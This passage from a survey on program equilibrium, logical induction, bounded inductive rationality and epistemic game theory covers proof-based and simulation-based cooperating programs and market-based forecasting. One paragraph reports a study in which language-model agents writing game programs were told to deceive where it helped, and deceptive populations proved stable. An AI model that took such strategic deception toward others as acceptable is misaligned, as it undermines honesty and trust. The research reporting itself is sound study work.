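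The condition is that f(k) grows fast enough. Let E(n) be an upper bound on the number of characters the system needs to prove that a proof of n characters exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k). The logarithm appears because the proof has to mention k, which takes about log k characters in binary, while the rest of the proof hardly grows. For example, writing 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits. Critch estimates that E(n) could be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems. If so, FairBot's limit, f(k) = k, easily satisfies the condition.

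Cooperation between differently written programs requires a further allowance, because a proof about an opponent may have to include the opponent's code. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, if three conditions hold:

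- E(c log k) grows more slowly than k for every constant c.
- f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every c, but more slowly than k.
- G(ℓ) increases with ℓ and is greater than 6 × f(2^ℓ).

For example, if E(n) is proportional to n, then f(k) = (log₂ k)² is a valid choice, and G(ℓ) must be greater than 6ℓ². For an opponent 1,000 characters long, the program has to allow more than six million extra characters of proof.

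The theorem does not give the size of the threshold, and searching for proofs is slow. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^170 texts of 100 characters. A practical theorem prover would examine only promising candidates, so it could miss the proof that cooperation depends on. Duclaux and colleagues also consider the search impractical to run. They determine what their programs do by proving theorems about them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof.

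They also find a difficulty for programs that need to know that another program's search has failed. PrudentBot solved this problem by using a stronger formal system, but a program with a length limit would need a longer proof. When a search limited to proofs of k characters fails, there is no guarantee that its failure can be proved within k characters. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It cannot find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. Its search therefore fails and it defects. If a proof of that failure, and therefore of its defection, always fitted within k characters, the program would have found it.

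This leaves some simple matches unresolved. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is the same as CupodBot's. It therefore cooperates with a FairBot that has a limit on proof length. To cooperate in return, that FairBot has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and nobody knows whether the proof fits within the limit. If it doesn't, FairBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates. The answer depends on an open problem in logic about how many characters a system needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction within a given length.

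### Simulation that stops at random

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019, which Conitzer and Oesterheld call the ε-grounded FairBot. With probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it plays against itself, the chain of simulations almost certainly ends. The last copy cooperates, and each copy before it does the same, back to the original program.

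With ε = 0.1, a program starts a simulation with probability 0.9. That simulation starts another with probability 0.9, so a second nested call occurs with probability 0.9², a third with probability 0.9³, and so on. The expected number of nested calls is therefore

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9.

Ten programs run on average, including the original. The chain reaches 50 nested calls about once in 200 games. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example uses ε = 0.01, which raises the average to 100 programs.

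If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, an average of 1.4, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. Unlike FairBot, the program sometimes cooperates with a defector and gets 0. A smaller ε makes this rarer but lengthens the chain.

The method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 0.9, every copy starts 1.8 new copies on average, so the number of copies tends to grow. The probability q that a program halts satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.9q², because both of its simulations must halt. The halting probability is the smallest solution, 1/9. If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, all copies at a given depth can stop together, and the simulations will almost certainly end.

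### Programs that follow different rules

CliqueBot fails to cooperate whenever two players write their programs differently, but proof-based programs tolerate many differences. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the Löb argument. The two systems can even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one whose axioms include the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

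A FairBot that looks for proofs can also cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld examines this pairing in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Let A be the statement that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate. If A is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program does too, whether it cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. So if A is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem then shows that A is true.

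Other differences prevent cooperation. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, their name for a FairBot with a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues settle the question for their formal system by swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs. This turns each program into the other and leaves the length of every proof unchanged, so the two must play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every limit k, so giving the programs more time does not help.

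A program can also make its cooperation depend on something its opponent cannot prove. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, which searches for proofs in a system K steps stronger than PA and whose cooperation depends on a fact that only still stronger systems can prove. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

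No program does best against every opponent, because for any program there is another that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues reply that programs designed to punish one particular opponent are unlikely to arise naturally, and that PrudentBot may be good enough against the programs a player would actually meet. They leave open whether anyone can state this precisely.

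### Too many equilibria

Players who can read each other's code perfectly still have to choose which programs to submit, and Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that they have many options. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises the result: programs can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a game played only once. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets at least what they could guarantee on their own, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

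Suppose Alice's program cooperates with probability 1/2 and Bob's always cooperates, but each defects unless the opponent's code exactly matches the code it was written to check for. Alice gets 4 on average and Bob gets 1.5. Bob would prefer an equal split, but any other program would earn him at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium. If Alice and Bob each submit the program from the equilibrium that favours them, neither program matches what the other checks for, so both defect and get 1.

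Cooper and colleagues characterise the equilibria that programs can sustain by simulating each other. They prove a folk theorem for programs that share a source of random numbers. Without a shared source, simulation still supports a wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's original program, but not everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Robustness to small changes in code therefore rules out some possible agreements but leaves many.

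Evolution might select among them. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a library of eight programs, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. They found three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third group is a single equilibrium in which players choose among three programs at random and both cooperate with probability 11/18.

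They then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common if it earns more than average. Every population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, though this falls to 95.9% if the unresolved questions about proof length turn out the other way. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. These results suggest that cooperation is easy to reach in a population that can adjust over time. But the researchers chose the programs, and two strangers who submit code only once have no chance to adjust.

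Barasz and colleagues add that the prisoner's dilemma is unusually simple because mutual cooperation is an obvious target. In games with several good outcomes, players using versions of FairBot and PrudentBot still have to coordinate or bargain. For example, three players dividing a prize by majority vote could read each other's code and still disagree about who should get what.

### Code that is only partly readable

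Most agents can't read each other's code in full. Barasz and colleagues call perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and present their theorems as evidence that cooperation based on it is possible rather than practical.

Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when each program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Suppose a player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent observes. A defector can then look the same as a cooperator, so the opponent can't respond to the difference. The researchers prove that if this is true of both players, the only pure equilibrium outcomes (those without random choice of programs) are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

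Cooperation can survive if players receive enough information. In the experiments, each program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With α = 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative one appears at 0.48. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on the structure of the code. With α = 1, cooperation requires full transparency. These thresholds apply to the same eight programs, so they don't show how much information other agents would need. A program that acts on incomplete information can also cooperate with a defector, which FairBot never does.

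### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Language models can read code without searching for formal proofs, but they are sometimes wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to check the predictions. To prevent models from relying on familiar names, the researchers also tested versions without comments and with meaningless names for every variable and function.

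OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% on the version with meaningless names. Some weaker models improved when they had to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test does not involve mutual prediction, because the strategies face a fixed opponent and do not read the model's code.

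In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, each with ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The new programs could also read each other's code during play. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, on the prisoner's dilemma and on a game in which players collect coins on a grid.

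The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and were mostly variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play. The agents still adapted to each other between stages. In the later stages, a language model judge classified only 9.9% of the new strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

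Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how the three types of agent would spread through a population. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The researchers call the results approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three types of agent and did not check whether some other program could earn more. Since each game lasted ten rounds, the agents could also have cooperated through reciprocity, without reading each other's code.

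Duclaux and colleagues used language models to prove facts about programs rather than to play. Over roughly two months, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of about 159,000 lines of Lean, including proofs of what pairs of programs do. Lean checked every proof, so an error by a language model could not produce a false theorem. However, the agents did this work before any game and without a deadline.

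*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes that language models act as approximate interpreters of each other's policies during play. Such an agent could respond to code it cannot fully analyse, but Löb's theorem would not guarantee cooperation, because a model's judgement that its opponent will cooperate is not a proof. Conitzer and Oesterheld identify a more general gap. Program equilibrium assumes that the people submitting programs already reason well, and does not explain how an agent could learn for itself to use something like the ε-grounded FairBot.

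## How can an agent put probabilities on a computation it has no time to finish?

A player can know exactly which program an opponent has submitted and still not know what it will do. Suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies submits a program that takes a year to run. The matcher has read the code but must choose heads or tails within a minute, which is too little time to run the program or find a proof about it. The matcher can only guess, even though the code already determines the mismatcher's choice. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to compute.

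Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish uncertainty about a computation's result from uncertainty about the world. Someone who knows a computer's program may be unsure of its output because they haven't seen its input, such as the result of a coin toss, and thinking for longer won't settle that. But if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can work out the output by thinking for long enough.

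### Where ordinary probability theory fails

In standard probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the year-long program would play heads. Its code and the rules of arithmetic together imply this, and the matcher is certain of both, so it must immediately give heads a probability of 1. If the program would play tails, that probability must be 0. A forecast of 1/2 breaks the rule in both cases, although it seems sensible.

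The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule until somebody has proved the implication. The matcher may then forecast 1/2, but it may also forecast 0.99, because nothing determines the forecast before the proof. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds more generally that satisfying the laws of probability takes computation, so nobody should expect a reasoner with limited computing power to obey them.

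The traditional argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this standard is too strict for logical facts. A bookmaker who has already run the year-long program can take money from a matcher who offers bets at even odds, however sensible those odds were. Logical induction also uses betting but limits the bookmaker's computing time.

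### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.75 for "the program plays heads" represents a probability of 3/4.

A separate program, the deductive process, outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, it might list every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters. The days are stages of a calculation, and the reasoner has more computing time at each stage.

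A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. It must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's success by valuing its cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on.

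Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't settle A or B separately. If a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1 once "A or B" is on the list.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it, which means making unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that meets this criterion can still be wrong about many things.

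### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary program can compute prices that meet this criterion. The program anticipates what the traders will do and sets prices that leave them no way to profit. Each day it takes four steps:

1. It takes some traders from an endless list of polynomial-time traders, and includes more of them as time passes.
2. It scales down the orders of any trader that might exceed its budget.
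3. It adds the orders together to form one combined trader, whose orders depend on that day's prices.
4. It finds prices at which the combined trader can't make a worthwhile profit, and publishes them.

The fourth step is simple when there is only one sentence. Suppose the combined trader buys shares at a price of 0.3 and sells them at 0.6. Because its orders change continuously with the price, it does neither at some price in between. If it would buy at every price, the program can set the price to 1, because nobody profits by paying $1 for a share worth at most $1. If it would sell at every price, the program can set the price to 0, because nobody profits by selling a share for nothing. With several sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist.

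### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove properties of logical inductors by describing traders that would get rich if those properties failed. For example, if a sentence's price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. So the price of every sentence converges. The limit is 1 if the sentence is provable, 0 if its negation is provable, and strictly between 0 and 1 if neither is.

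A guarantee that holds only in the limit is little use to a matcher with one minute, but logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose the matcher faces a new program every day, and all of them play heads. Proving this takes one day for the first program, ten days for the second, a hundred for the third, and so on. If a polynomial-time program can write down the sentences "program n plays heads", the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying cheap shares and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

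If the outcomes have no pattern that can be computed efficiently, the prices approach the overall frequency. The price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10% for large n, provided the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. Likewise, if the opponents' coins depend on remote digits of π and half of them are heads, the price of heads approaches 1/2. When exactly one of several outcomes must occur, the sum of their prices approaches 1, even while nobody can tell which outcome is correct.

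A logical inductor can even form useful expectations about programs that never halt, such as two programs that simulate each other. It may never become certain that they will run forever. But in a sequence of such programs, the probability it assigns to "program n halts within the time limit" approaches 0 as n grows, for any computable limit, however fast the limit grows with n.

These results depend only on how long it takes to write down the sentence about the opponent's program, not on how long the program takes to run. A logical inductor is itself a program, so the sentences can describe the prices of a second logical inductor. Each can then learn patterns in the other's behaviour, whereas AIXI, the ideal single agent, has no hypothesis that describes another AIXI.

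### A sentence about its own price

A prediction that affects what it predicts corresponds to a sentence about its own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8. If the price is 0.6, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 40 cents per share. If the price is 0.9, it is false and a seller gains 90 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying below 0.8 to selling at 0.8 or above would profit at every price.

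Continuity prevents this. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at 0.79, sells 10 at 0.81, and adjusts its order steadily in between. At 0.80 it makes no trade, so it can't profit. A more sensitive trader can switch over a narrower range of prices, but it still makes no trade at some price within that range. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to 0.8 as n increases. The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below. The proportion of true sentences so far also keeps returning to about 0.8.

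The same approach applies to the mismatcher from the diagonal argument. Suppose its program computes the price of "the mismatcher plays heads in round n" and plays heads exactly when that price is below 1/2. The prices then converge to 1/2, which is also the only consistent forecast in matching pennies. But a matcher who plays heads when the price is at least 1/2, and tails otherwise, still loses every round, because the mismatcher computes the same price and makes the opposite choice.

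### Slow learning and long calculations

These theorems describe what happens in the limit and do not give a date by which a forecast will be good. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, the market would still meet the logical induction criterion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

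No program can tell, for every sentence, how close its price is to its limit. Such a program could compute every limit to any accuracy, which would make the limits lower semicomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the limits are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

A logical inductor also can't run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could compute the day's prices in advance and find out whether the sentence about its own price was true. The trader would then place a fixed order to buy if the sentence was true and sell if it was false. With a threshold of 0.8, this earns at least about 20 cents per share. By waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, the trader could gain without limit while never risking more than $1 at a time. This is another diagonal argument, and it shows that the forecaster has to be slower than every trader it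 must keep from exploiting its prices.

A logical inductor can run faster if its traders get less computing time, but it will learn fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Choosing an action

Forecasts do not by themselves tell an agent what to do. An obvious approach is to ask, for each action, what reward the agent should expect if it takes that action, and then to take the best one. The probability of a reward given an action is

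P(reward and action) / P(action).

An agent that knows its own code may well be able to prove that it won't take the action. P(action) is then 0 or approaches 0, so the ratio is undefined or unreliable.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows how a mistaken estimate can last. Suppose a trader with more money than the others bets that the reward will be low if the agent takes a certain action. The agent then expects a low reward from that action and chooses another, so the bet is never settled. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round. The agent never finds out that the action it avoids might be the best one available.

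Agents that choose by searching for proofs can make a similar mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys such difficulties for agents that are part of the world they reason about, including the five-and-ten problem. In this problem, an agent that knows its own code and the rules has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It goes through a list of statements of the form "taking the $5 note earns x, and taking the $10 note earns y", finds the first one that PA proves, and takes the note with the higher stated value. Here "taking the note earns x" means only "if the agent takes the note, it gets x".

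Suppose the first statement on the list, S, is "taking the $5 note earns $5, and taking the $10 note earns $0".

1. If PA proves S, the agent takes the $5 note, because 5 is more than 0. PA can verify this by reading the agent's code.
2. If the agent takes the $5 note, S is true. The first half follows from the rules. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10 note, and in classical logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
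3. Steps 1 and 2 together give PA ⊢ □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 note.

PA has proved nothing false, but the agent has given up $5. It would have taken the $10 note if the list had begun with the statement that the notes earn $5 and $10, which PA can also prove. A programmer could put the list in the right order for this problem, but only by already knowing the answer. The entry *spurious counterfactuals* on the forum LessWrong uses that name for evaluations like S, which make an action look bad and are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. A player in a game might similarly prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defect for that reason, and never learn whether the opponent would have cooperated.

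*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes one remedy, the chicken rule: if the agent proves that it will take the $5 note, it takes the $10 note. The rules imply that taking the $10 note earns $10, so together with S they imply that the agent takes the $5 note. If PA proved S, the chicken rule would therefore make the agent take the $10 note, and PA would have proved a false statement. So PA can't prove S if it proves only true statements.

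Garrabrant compares this rule to exploration, in which an agent using a logical inductor takes every action with some small probability. Exploration gives the agent evidence about actions it would normally avoid. However, this evidence comes from rounds in which the agent acted at random, and an opponent who can recognise those rounds may behave differently in them.

*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that agents should ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it beforehand. A reply objects that this is essentially causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action causes. The approach may therefore fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve.

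### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rewards only for the options an agent chooses, so it avoids the question of what the other options would have earned. The agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each round, it chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory requires the agent to maximise only the current round's reward.

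The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests. In the rounds where the agent rejects the higher promise, this record must tend to minus infinity.

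A BRIA can therefore keep rejecting an attractive promise only if the hypothesis has failed to deliver in tests.

Suppose a BRIA faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, with a reward of 0.5 for the $5 note and 1 for the $10 note. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 note and predicts a reward of 1. The prediction is correct in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be 1. Because the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also approach 1, so it takes the $10 note in nearly every round. This holds even if the agent starts out convinced that the $10 note is worthless, because it must eventually test that belief.

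Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a decision in which even a perfect reasoner can't choose the better option. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values would also know its own choice. If that choice was A, B would be worth more, and if it was B, A would be worth more. A BRIA gets 0 whenever it chooses B, while a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the BRIA learns from experience to choose A in nearly every round.

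BRIAs can also handle the uncertainty of the player with one minute to decide. Suppose one option pays a known amount and the other pays a digit far into the binary expansion of π, which is 0 or 1. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it learns to take the known amount when that amount is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below. Oesterheld and colleagues claim only that the agent will learn to bet sensibly after many decisions, so its early bets may be poor.

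An agent that followed whichever hypothesis had brought it the most reward could be misled by its choice of tests. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the best option and another often recommends a worse one. If the agent tests the first only in rounds where every option is poor, the second will look better. The agent avoids this mistake by comparing each reward with the reward the hypothesis promised for that round.

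### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and can no longer win.

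Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, so that even one without money will eventually get another chance. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, these allowances total about 24. Since the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, it overestimates by less than 0.00003 per round on average.

But a good hypothesis can take an enormous number of rounds to win its first bid. Suppose the 1,000th hypothesis is excellent and the winning bid is usually 0.5. With this allowance, the hypothesis would need more than 10^217,000 rounds to save enough to win. Other allowances can shorten the wait, but the theory, like logical induction, guarantees good behaviour only in the limit.

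The computing time per round is more modest. If the hypotheses run within some time limit, the auction needs that limit multiplied by a factor, which can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The auction can't run within the limit. If it did, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this promise without ever testing it, which violates the coverage condition. A BRIA is therefore always slightly too slow to belong to the class of hypotheses it considers, so this class does not solve the grain of truth problem.

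### What happens when two BRIAs play each other

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two results about a pair of BRIAs that play the same game over and over. The first is a minimum for any such pair, provided their hypotheses include the simplest fixed recommendations. In the long run, each player's average payoff is at least what they could guarantee with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, this minimum is 1. (Dividing all the payoffs by 5 puts them in the required range.)

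The second result is a folk theorem. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their minimum, there is a pair of BRIAs whose long-run frequencies of play come arbitrarily close to that pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, some pairs cooperate in nearly every round, while others defect in nearly every round, with just enough mutual cooperation to lift both players' average payoffs above 1. The theorem does not determine which outcome two independently designed BRIAs would reach.

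The proof shows how cooperation can survive. The two agents cooperate in most rounds, but occasionally one tests hypotheses that promise higher payoffs while the other chooses the action that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 5 earns only 1 in these tests, so its record falls by 4 each time. The agent can then keep rejecting the hypothesis, even though defecting in an ordinary round would earn 5. The agents must coordinate these tests, which takes considerable prior agreement.

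Oesterheld and colleagues regard the possibility of cooperation as an attractive feature of the theory. They contrast BRIAs with learners that minimise regret, which necessarily end up defecting in this game. Regret is the shortfall in reward compared with other available choices. Cooperation between BRIAs also differs from cooperation through grim trigger in a repeated game, because each BRIA aims only at its reward in the current round.

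In matching pennies the same theorem looks less attractive. Neither player can guarantee more than 0 by always choosing the same side of the coin, so the minimum is 0. Some pair of BRIAs therefore plays so that the matcher wins about 99% of the rounds, although the mismatcher could win half of them on average by tossing a fair coin. The definition does not require an agent to randomise, which Oesterheld and colleagues defend by arguing that a theory of rationality should not depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

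They leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to a Nash equilibrium. The 99% example shows that not every pair converges to one, since the only equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins. A proof of convergence would need further conditions on how the agents choose and test their hypotheses.

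## Can beliefs about beliefs be written down in full, or must they be cut off?

A logical inductor can learn to predict an opponent without representing what the opponent believes, but game theorists usually describe those beliefs directly. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Ann's first-order belief is the probability she gives to Bob playing heads. Her second-order belief also covers Bob's first-order belief about her coin. Her third-order belief also covers his second-order belief, and so on without end. Nobody could list all these beliefs, but a small table can sometimes describe them all.

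### Types

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the method in 1967. Each player has a set of possible types, and a type is a probability distribution over the other player's action and type. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an example with two types for each player. With coins as the actions, it looks like this:

| Type | What a player of this type believes |
|---|---|
| A1 (Ann) | Bob plays heads and is type B1, with probability 1 |
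| A2 (Ann) | Bob is type B2, and plays heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.7 |
| B1 (Bob) | With probability 0.5, Ann plays heads and is type A2; with probability 0.5, she plays tails and is type A1 |
| B2 (Bob) | Ann plays tails and is type A2, with probability 1 |

If Ann is type A1, the table gives her beliefs of every order:

1. She is certain that Bob will play heads.
2. She is certain that Bob thinks she is equally likely to play heads or tails.
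3. She is certain that Bob gives probability 0.5 to her expecting tails with probability 0.7.
4. She is certain that Bob gives probability 0.5 to her being certain that he is certain she will play tails.

The definition of a type is circular because it refers to the other player's types. This circularity is harmless because finding each further order of belief only requires looking up another row.

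A type has to specify a player's joint beliefs about the other player's actions and types. In a matching pennies example, Ann should play heads if she is type A1 and tails if she is type A2. If Bob is type B1, he expects tails from A1 and heads from A2, so he thinks she will make the worse choice whichever type she is. If he instead expected heads from A1 and tails from A2, he would think she was rational, even though he would give the same probabilities as before to each action and each type. Siniscalchi points out that game theorists need this joint information to express the assumption that one player believes another is rational.

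### A space that contains every type

The table leaves out most possible beliefs. For example, neither of Ann's types gives heads a probability of 0.6. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, which includes everything a coherent player could believe. Other researchers had published similar constructions in 1979.

Siniscalchi explains a later version by Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel. It starts with every possible infinite list of beliefs and removes the incoherent ones. In a coherent list, the beliefs at every order agree with those at lower orders. For example, Ann's second-order belief includes a forecast of Bob's coin, which must match her first-order forecast. The construction also removes any list in which Ann is not certain that Bob is coherent, or not certain that he is certain that she is, and so on. Each remaining list corresponds to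 exactly one probability distribution over the other player's action and remaining lists, so it is a type in Harsanyi's sense. Every type in any smaller table matches one of these lists.

This settles whether a consistent description of endless mutual beliefs exists, but not how an agent could compute or learn its type. *Data as Commodity* (2025) calls the universal space the correct general answer but "useless for computation", because the second level already consists of probability distributions on a continuum and the third of distributions on those. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) notes that there are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models of an agent, so many types match no program.

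A type's beliefs can also be wrong. A player of type A1 is certain that Bob will play heads, but Bob may still play tails. The universal space contains this mistaken type as well as every accurate one, and it gives an agent no reason to start from any of them.

### A belief that no model can contain

The universal type space depends on beliefs being probabilities. If beliefs are all-or-nothing, some of them may have no place in any model. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, published in 2006, prove this with a sentence about Ann and Bob:

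Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

An assumption here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

1. Suppose she does. Bob's assumption, as she sees it, is "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". This is true, so in her view his assumption is right, and she doesn't believe that it is wrong.
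2. Suppose she doesn't. Then the same assumption is false, so in her view it is wrong, and she does believe that it is wrong.

Both answers lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

To make the argument precise, Brandenburger and Keisler give each player a set of states. In each state, a player considers some of the other player's states possible and rules out the rest. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes the statement if she also considers possible every state of his in which it is true. For example, if the states she considers possible are exactly those in which Bob plays heads, she assumes that he plays heads. She also believes that he plays heads or tails, but does not assume it.

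The precise version replaces "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with the statement D that, in every state Ann considers possible for Bob, he rules out Ann's actual state. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. If D is true of Ann, take any state of Bob that she considers possible. By D, Bob rules out her state. But Bob assumes D, so he considers possible every state in which D is true, including hers.
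2. If D is false of Ann, she considers possible some state of Bob in which he does not rule out her state. But Bob assumes D, so he considers possible only states in which D is true. D is therefore true of her.

The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox is another diagonal argument. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, reduce it to William Lawvere's 1969 lemma, which also covers Russell's paradox and the halting problem. They extend the paradox to chains of any length, in which one player believes that a second believes that a third assumes something. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) analyses it as an example of a formula that cannot be believed.

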